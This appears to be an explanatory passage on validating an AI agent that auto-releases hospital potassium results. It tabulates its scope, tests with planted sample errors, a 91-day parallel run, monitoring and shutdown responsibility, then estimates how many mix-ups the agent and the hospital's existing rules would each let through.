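| Scope | adults with a potassium of 3.0 to 6.0 mmol/L and an earlier result within three days; people review all others |
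| Authority | written rules decide first; the agent can only add holds |
| Version | open model on the hospital's server; records of its instructions, tools, processor and middleware |
| Written rules | 180 logic tests, all as expected; a haemolysed sample sent through every analyser |
| Repeated runs | 40 dangerous cases, 59 runs each over ten days; 38 held every time, 2 released at least once |
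| Correction | a new written rule that holds both of those cases |
| Planted EDTA | 59 of 59 held (at least 95%) |
| Planted drip fluid | 80 of 100 held (at least 72%) |
| Planted mix-ups on the same ward | 84 of 120 held (at least 62%) |
| Correct samples | 90 of 3,000 held |
| Parallel run | 91 days; of 30,000 results the agent would have released, reviewers who could not see its decisions would have held none |
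| Updates | automatic release stops after any change until the new version passes the stored cases and planted errors |
| Monitoring | 500 stored cases and 20 random rechecks a day; 15 outside cases a year |
| Logs | all inputs, tool calls and decisions, for at least two years |
| Responsibility | director's signature and a named person on each shift who can switch the agent off |

The other tests remain valid after the correction because the new written rule only adds holds. Limiting the scope also saves work. The hospital has no evidence about newborns or patients without an earlier result, so it has people review their results instead of spending another year collecting that evidence.

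The reviewers found no errors in the parallel run's 30,000 releases, which puts the false-release rate below 1 in 10,000 if they recognised every error. The planted mix-ups suggest that they didn't. If 1 sample in 1,000 is a mix-up, about 31 passed through the parallel run, and an agent that misses 30% of them would have released about nine, yet the reviewers objected to none. The hospital may have been lucky or had unusually careful nurses, but more probably the reviewers missed those nine as well. An inspector who read only the parallel run would underestimate the risk, so the file needs the results from the planted mix-ups as well.

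The hospital would process about 120,000 such results a year, including about 120 mix-ups. If it relied on a potassium delta check like the one tested in Calgary, which caught about 10% of swaps, it would release about 108 of the mix-ups. The agent and the rules together would release about 36, but staff would have to review roughly 3,600 correct results a year that the agent had held.

Whether this is good enough depends on the comparison the regulator chooses. Compared with the hospital's existing rules, the agent would keep about 72 more mix-ups a year from reaching a doctor unnoticed. If the regulator instead set a ceiling of 1 false release in 10,000, mix-ups alone would put both the agent and the existing rules over it. None of CLIA, CAP and ISO 15189 sets a ceiling on false releases, so this choice has not arisen under them.
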